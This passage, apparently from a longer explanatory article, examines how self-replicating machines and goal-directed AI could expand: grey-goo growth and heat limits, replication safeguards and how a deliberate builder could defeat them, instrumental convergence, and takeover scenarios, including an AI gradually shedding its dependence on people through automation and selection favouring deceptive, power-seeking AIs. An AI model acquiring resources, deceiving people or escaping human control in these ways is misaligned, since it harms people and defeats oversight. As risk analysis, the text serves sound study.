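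Exponential growth would reach these limits after surprisingly few doublings. Starting from today's 18 terawatts, it takes a little over four doublings to fill the desert and a little over eight to cover all land:

| Doubling time | Time to fill the desert | Time to cover all land |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 10 weeks | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 11.6 years | 50 years | 97 years |

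Shortages of raw materials could limit expansion earlier. At about 100 terawatts, Binder's design would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite layers contain. Seawater could provide more iodine, and he thinks other designs could avoid caesium. Covering all land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but geologists estimate that miners could extract only 1.5 billion tonnes, including copper that might become extractable in future.

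Machines that did not rely on sunlight would need less land, but heat would limit their growth, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up warming its surroundings. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If reactors added 1 per cent to this, or about 1,200 terawatts, the planet would have to warm by about 0.7 degrees to radiate the extra heat into space, not counting further warming from melting ice and other side effects. That is only six doublings above the world's current energy use. A little over three more doublings would bring the warming to about 7 degrees.

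Solar panels add less heat than a nuclear reactor producing the same electricity, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. The difference is smaller on pale sand, which reflects more light than dark ground. If the sand reflects 35 per cent of the light and the panels 10 per cent, each square metre of panel absorbs about 50 watts more than the sand did, while delivering 40 watts of electricity. A reactor delivering the same 40 watts releases about 120 watts of heat, including the heat from using the electricity. On dark ground such as a forest, panels would add very little heat, but they would take the light that the trees need.

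## Arguments that machines could reproduce without regard for humans

Limits on sunlight, land and heat would eventually stop a population of machines from growing, but by then the machines might have taken much of what people and other living things need. Some writers fear that mindless machines could multiply that far because nothing stopped them sooner. Others expect machines with goals to multiply because more machines can achieve more, or expect competition to favour machines and owners that devote no resources to anyone else.

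### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularized nanotechnology, introduced the term "grey goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. By nanotechnology he meant building things from individual atoms and molecules, using machines about as small as those inside living cells. He imagined one such machine in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them, and they would keep multiplying until the chemicals ran out.

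Outside the bottle of chemicals, the machines could use living things as raw material. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario is known as "grey goo", though the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler's point was that machines able to wipe out life might still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

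His argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds a microscopic machine that can copy itself outdoors.
2. Living things contain the materials and energy it needs.
3. It multiplies faster than life can recover or people can respond.
4. It has no reason to stop.

A mindless machine would not limit its own reproduction unless its designers built it to do so. There is also good support for the premise that living things could provide the materials and energy it needs. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, points out that carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter but is about a thousand times rarer in rock, which also contains little usable energy. A tree could supply both carbon and fuel.

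It is much less clear that anyone could build the machine. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which lists five abilities that the machine would have to combine in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and turn these into new machines.

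Bacteria already do all this, and the fastest can double in 15 to 20 minutes. But each kind can digest only certain foods, and only in suitable conditions. In more than three billion years, evolution has not produced an organism that eats every kind of living thing and spreads without limit. This suggests such a machine would be very hard to build, but doesn't prove it impossible, because engineers can use materials and designs that no organism has used. Freitas thinks such a machine is highly unlikely to appear by accident.

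A machine that consumed only one material would be simpler than one that consumed many. Freitas considers such machines the greatest near-term risk, and gives the example of one that consumes asphalt and tyre rubber. The world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and cars would carry the machines between roads.

### How fast grey goo could spread and how hot it would get

Freitas wrote the first quantitative study of grey goo. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Living things weigh about 5 trillion tonnes in total and contain enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines. One machine would need about 109 doublings to produce that weight of machines, which would take about three hours. Freitas's own formula gives about two hours, because he assumed each machine could use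 the finished parts of its copy before the whole copy was ready.

Travel time and scarce ingredients would slow this down. Machines that drifted on the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. If somebody released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would need only six hours, but an accident would normally begin in one place. A design that used a lot of sulphur, which is scarce, might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or about five days instead of three hours.

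Heat would slow the machines much more. Freitas took Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules, unless the designers had made efficiency a priority. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer, until

sunlight + heat from the machines = 4πR²εσT⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, and σ is a physical constant. By this formula, a planet that is 4 degrees warmer radiates about 10,000 terawatts more. The table shows Freitas's results for the last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of all living matter.

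| Warming the machines cause | Time for the last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Time at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19 degrees | About 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 degrees, when water boils | About 12 days | 17 minutes |

The last column assumes machines that waste almost no energy, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

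The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Drexler estimated 100 megajoules for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas applied this to each kilogram of living matter, most of which would end up as waste. If the estimate is applied only to the machines, the whole conversion releases about 1.2 × 10²³ joules. The Earth could radiate this in about four and a half months while staying 4 degrees warmer, or in about six months with the more realistic value of ε that Freitas also gives. Either period would still leave time to notice. Heat would also slow fast replicators early in the conversion. At 100 seconds per copy, they would reach the 19-degree limit after converting only about a hundred-thousandth of all living matter.

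Slower replicators would give off less heat, but living things would have more time to grow back. Freitas estimates that the replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

He concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect every kind of grey goo early enough to stop it. That conclusion is less convincing for replicators that don't begin by eating living things. He describes a dust of solar-powered machines that float in the air and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. Two days after the first machine was released, the dust could block out the sun worldwide. Satellites would notice the dimming only about three and a half hours before that. Even detectors that could find the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final density would give only about 14 hours' warning.

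As a defence, Freitas proposed launching a fleet of tiny flying robots from a million sites around the world to sweep the air with nets. Nobody can build these robots either. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up such technologies, objected that this kind of shield would itself be too dangerous to use.

Replicators could multiply on the seabed using methane before they moved to land. Freitas argues that thermometers could detect them once they released 0.005 watts per square metre. But he puts the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior at 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much, so the extra warmth might be hard to pick out. His calculation also assumes still water, but currents would carry some of the heat away.

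Replicators made from rock would be slower, because they would have to rely on sunlight. Even if they covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to match the weight of living things.

### Why manufacturers would not need free-living replicators

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that industry has no use for anything like grey goo. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that machines that don't replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to make things from molecules. He complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues.

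One proposal is a desktop factory in which tiny machines are fixed in place and pass parts to one another. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket, because it can't work without the power, materials and instructions the factory supplies. The machine is also cheaper than one built to survive outdoors, since it doesn't need equipment to digest leaves or withstand sunlight. A specialised robot factory has a similar cost advantage over robots that copy themselves.

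If manufacturers never combine the five abilities in one machine, no mistake on a production line will release grey goo. But someone might still build it on purpose. Drexler and Phoenix wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, though they expected weapons made by ordinary nanofactories to be a bigger problem.

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that whether a machine can self-replicate is almost no guide to how dangerous it is. It compares two desktop factories. The first makes tiny blocks from acetylene gas and assembles them into products. The second receives the blocks ready-made and only assembles them. The second is easier to turn into a replicator because it could consist entirely of blocks. The first would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself, but it would be far more useful to a hostile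 government because it can make the blocks.

The example shows that a replicator with low closure can be less dangerous than a machine that cannot copy itself. Self-replication still matters because a replicator that needs only sunlight and soil, unlike either factory, does not stop when deliveries stop.

### Design limits

If people build replicators, they can design the machines to depend on something supplied from outside. Worries about runaway machines also led to voluntary rules. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, writes that accepting responsibility for the risks of a new technology is "not optional".

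One way to limit machines' ability to reproduce is to keep the instructions outside them. In a broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends every step to all the machines at once, and they stop when someone turns the transmitter off. Another way is to make the machines depend on a supplied part or fuel, preferably one that does not occur in nature. Freitas and Merkle describe a system that does both. Tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms on the opposite surface, so their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, electricity and control signals from outside, so an arm that fell off could not copy itself.

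Designers could also cap the number of generations. Each machine would carry a counter set one lower than its parent's, and a machine whose counter reached zero could not make copies. The cap must be low, because one machine becomes about a million after 20 doublings and more than a trillion after 40. The counter must also be reliable. If one copy in a million had a counter that never ran down, a population capped at 20 generations would on average contain about one such machine, and its descendants could multiply without limit. If each machine had two independent counters that each failed that rarely, the chance of both failing would be one in a trillion per copy.

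Freitas and Merkle expect each replicator to wear out after making some number of copies. The population can still grow indefinitely if replicators make, on average, more than one working copy each before they wear out.

All these limits work much better against accidents than against someone who wants the machines to spread:

| Limit | What it does against an accident | How a deliberate builder could get round it |
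|---|---|---|
| Instructions from outside | Stops machines that lose the signal | Use another transmitter, or store the instructions in each machine |
| A supplied part or fuel | Stops machines that get no deliveries | Build up a stockpile, or add equipment to make the part |
| A cap on generations | Limits how many machines can descend from one escaped machine | Remove the counter, or release many machines |

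A builder who understood the design could probably remove a counter easily. Storing the instructions in each machine would take more work, because each would need a memory and a computer. A supplied part is the best protection if it is very hard to make, like a computer chip. Governments could also monitor who buys the chips.

Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on replicators that find their own materials, but not on computer simulations of them. He and Merkle later argued for banning the most dangerous designs while allowing safer ones under supervision. They opposed a ban on all research into molecular manufacturing because they thought such a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that could develop defences.

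They support this with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German rockets hit London in the Second World War. The example is weak, because the British government could have funded rocket research itself during the nearly 70 years in between. A narrow ban also holds back defences less, because the nets that Freitas proposes would not need to replicate.

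Even a narrow ban would have to stop everyone, and Freitas and Merkle expect that some people would release grey goo for the same reasons that people release computer viruses. Many people who release viruses cannot write one and use someone else's. If nanofactories became common and could make a replicator from a downloaded file, governments would have to control the files or the factories, not just the few engineers who could design a replicator.

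### Why a machine with a goal might want more machines

A machine that can plan might multiply even if nobody designed it as a replicator. Suppose someone asks an AI to make as much aluminium as possible in 20 years. It starts with one smelter, which can either make aluminium to sell or spend two years making everything needed for a second smelter, including the power supply.

| Years spent copying | Smelters | Years of production that remain | Total production, in smelter-years |
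|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 16 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 512 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody told the AI to copy anything, but the best plan is to spend 16 to 18 years doing almost nothing but copying. The same would be true if it were making medicines or telescopes, because all these tasks go better with more machines and energy. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps.

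Some simple robots already copy themselves, only because the copies help with a job. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Amira Abdel-Rahman builds small robots that assemble structures from ready-made parts. According to Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, a computer program calculates how many robots a structure needs, then assigns each robot to work on the structure, make a copy of itself or build a bigger robot.

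Goals favour expansion when they are large or open-ended and leave enough time for copying to be worthwhile, so it is an exaggeration to say that almost any goal does. Copying would waste time if the aluminium task lasted one year, and one smelter would be enough if the customer wanted only ten smelter-years of aluminium. A company can give an AI smaller tasks, but a company that wants to grow has an open-ended goal of its own.

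The argument also depends on the machine ignoring harm to people. The usual example is an AI whose only instruction is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole planet into paperclips and machines for making them. A real machine would probably have more instructions, but they would have to cover every important way its work could hurt someone, including ways nobody had thought of.

Much of the harm could happen through ordinary purchases. A hectare of good land yields about eight tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1,600 at $200 a tonne. In a sunny place, solar panels covering half of that hectare would generate about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $17,500 even at one cent each. Ignoring costs, an AI buying land for its owner could therefore offer far more than a farmer. It would probably buy desert first, because desert is cheaper. Once the desert ran out, it would buy farmland,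 and food prices would rise. People with little money would suffer most, even if the AI had never dealt with them.

Copper could become too expensive for household wiring in the same way. Heat would be harder to deal with, because nobody has to buy the right to warm the planet. Each owner would get the full benefit of another power plant and bear only a tiny share of the warming.

Hod Lipson, whose laboratory at Columbia University built the budding robots, doesn't think that today's machines could multiply out of control, because people have to make their parts. He told Science News Explores that if robots one day make their own parts from materials that other robots collect, people will first have to make sure the robots' values match human values. He calls this a difficult problem and suggests teaching robots with many examples of good behaviour, much as parents teach children.

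Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, agrees that the problem is difficult, because the real world will always produce situations that nobody prepared for. Good examples may help a robot in similar situations, but an industry that doubled every year would soon create conditions unlike those in which people chose the examples. Jenkins still thinks robots will probably not take over the world anytime soon, and says he isn't very worried about it.

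### Would an AI doom itself by killing people?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that an AI that killed everyone this way would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a long chain of specialised companies in many countries. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, so even other companies find it hard to copy.

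A very capable AI might be able to work all this out, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure without trying, so an AI with long-term goals would be risking everything on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't make chips. If the AI practised first, people could notice it running a chip plant or a power grid much more easily than they could detect it lying about its intentions. It could instead force or persuade workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, in different countries.

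An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seize resources. Such an AI might still commit something like a murder-suicide, as people sometimes do.

The essay's argument is a good objection to the idea that an AI could safely kill everyone today. A reader replied that it doesn't establish how long an AI would need people, and that the essay overstates the difficulties because it contains no serious attempt to find ways around them. For example, the AI might stockpile chips while it learned to make more. If the stockpile included chips of every age and none lasted more than six years, half would still work after three years. The power grid would be a more urgent problem because it needs people to run it every day.

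Full automation would weaken the objection further, because the AI would no longer have to practise in secret. Companies would put it in charge of mines, power plants and chip factories to save money, and they would carefully check its work and correct its mistakes. The AI would learn to do without people in full view, but most observers would see only an industry becoming more efficient. The protection would disappear gradually. If robots ran everything except a few chip plants, the AI would still depend on the workers there, but it would have far fewer people to persuade or control.

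The objection also barely applies to milder forms of indifference. An AI that used up farmland or warmed the planet could leave its suppliers alone and still harm millions of other people. Grey goo could not recognise that it was destroying something it needed.

### Would competition favour indifferent machines?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even if most designers made considerate machines, inconsiderate ones might multiply faster. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successors because of them. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions as companies and armed forces compete, copying whatever works and dropping the rest. He thinks the systems that spread would often be ones that replace people, deceive them and gain power, because looking after another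 species is usually a competitive disadvantage.

Machines that avoid harming people can become a small minority even if doing so slows their reproduction only slightly. Suppose that two kinds of machine start in equal numbers. The indifferent kind doubles every year. The considerate kind uses a tenth of its output to avoid harming people, so its growth rate is a tenth lower. After ten years the considerate machines make up a third of the total, after 20 years a fifth, and after 50 years 3 per cent. Their number keeps growing throughout, and begins to fall only if the two kinds compete for the same land, energy or materials and these start to run short.

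Drexler argues that machines would be poor at evolving. If a mutation gives an animal a longer leg bone, its muscles, nerves and blood vessels usually grow to fit. If a copying error gives a machine a longer shaft, the shaft no longer fits its bearing, and the machine stops. Nearly every random change would do such damage, whereas evolution depends on many small changes that are harmless or useful. Hintze's self-copying language models fit this argument, since every text with an error failed until Hintze added comments that could change harmlessly.

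This makes it unlikely that simple replicators would evolve into something dangerous by accident, especially if they checked every copy against the original. It is a much weaker objection to Hendrycks's argument, which doesn't depend on random errors. An AI that designed its own successors could, as engineers do, change many parts of a machine at once and make sure they fit together. Such changes are much more likely than random mutations to produce working machines, so selection could act on them quickly.

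A more serious difficulty for Hendrycks's argument is that selection may favor considerate machines. As long as people decide which machines to copy, machines that harm their customers or break the law may leave fewer successors. Owners' preferences affected the RepRap printers, which became worse at copying themselves because owners preferred factory-made parts that worked better. But customers select for what they notice and care about. A buyer may reject a robot that breaks the furniture, yet choose the cheaper of two robots even if the factory that made it polluted a river. Customers would have even less influence if machines did most of the buying and selling among themselves.

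Governments can change what competition rewards. If polluting a river cost a factory more in fines than it saved, cleaner factories would grow faster. But the fines would have to apply to all competitors, or production could move to places without them.

### Owners who cannot afford to stop

Competition could also keep owners from limiting an automated industry. Binder thinks any agreement to limit it would be unstable, because owners who reinvest less than their rivals fall behind. His argument applies even if the machines do what their owners want.

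Binder's growth rates show how far a country could fall behind through restraint. After ten years, an economy that doubled every year would be 1,024 times its original size, while one that reinvested only half its output would be 64 times its original size. If two countries started out equal, the faster one would then have 16 times the output of the slower one. Binder also points out that a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production, which it could use to make drones and artillery shells, and that such an industry would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers.

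The slower country might not have to keep up. Restraint is unstable only if falling behind is dangerous, or if governments believe it is. A country with nuclear weapons might deter an attack from one that made 16 times as many drones, at least until the attacker could shoot down its missiles. An alliance of slower countries could also pool its output. And a country that was already 64 times as rich might be content without keeping up.

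Existing weapons treaties are only a somewhat encouraging precedent for limiting automated factories. Freitas and Merkle point out that treaties ban chemical weapons and restrict nuclear weapons to a handful of nations, and that international inspectors enforce the nuclear restrictions, although some governments have broken the rules. But countries lose little of economic value when they give up chemical weapons, whereas a treaty limiting automated factories would require them to give up most of their possible growth. Countries might more easily agree on rules that allowed growth but kept machines off certain land or limited the heat they released.

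Binder also worries that, within each country, rulers could ignore the population if machines produced the wealth and did the fighting. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and he argues that this has helped keep rulers accountable. He compares the change to horses becoming surplus when engines replaced them, and to states whose rulers live on oil revenue, writing that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

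Oil states are useful evidence, but not all of them fit the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with much of the revenue going into a public fund. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing people's work. But Norway still needs police officers, soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an unlawful order. A government with fully automated forces would not face that risk. Earlier rulers depended on peasants and conscripts without being accountable to them, so being needed is not enough, and people gain influence when they can organise and withhold what the ruler needs.

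Rulers who no longer needed their citizens might approve the next solar farm or smelter without asking who lived there, even if they felt no hostility toward them. Binder doesn't think this is inevitable. He calculates that within about a decade of full automation, the same industry could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. He also expects the early years of the boom to draw more people into factories, because robots would still be scarce. During those years, workers could still strike and governments would depend on their taxes.
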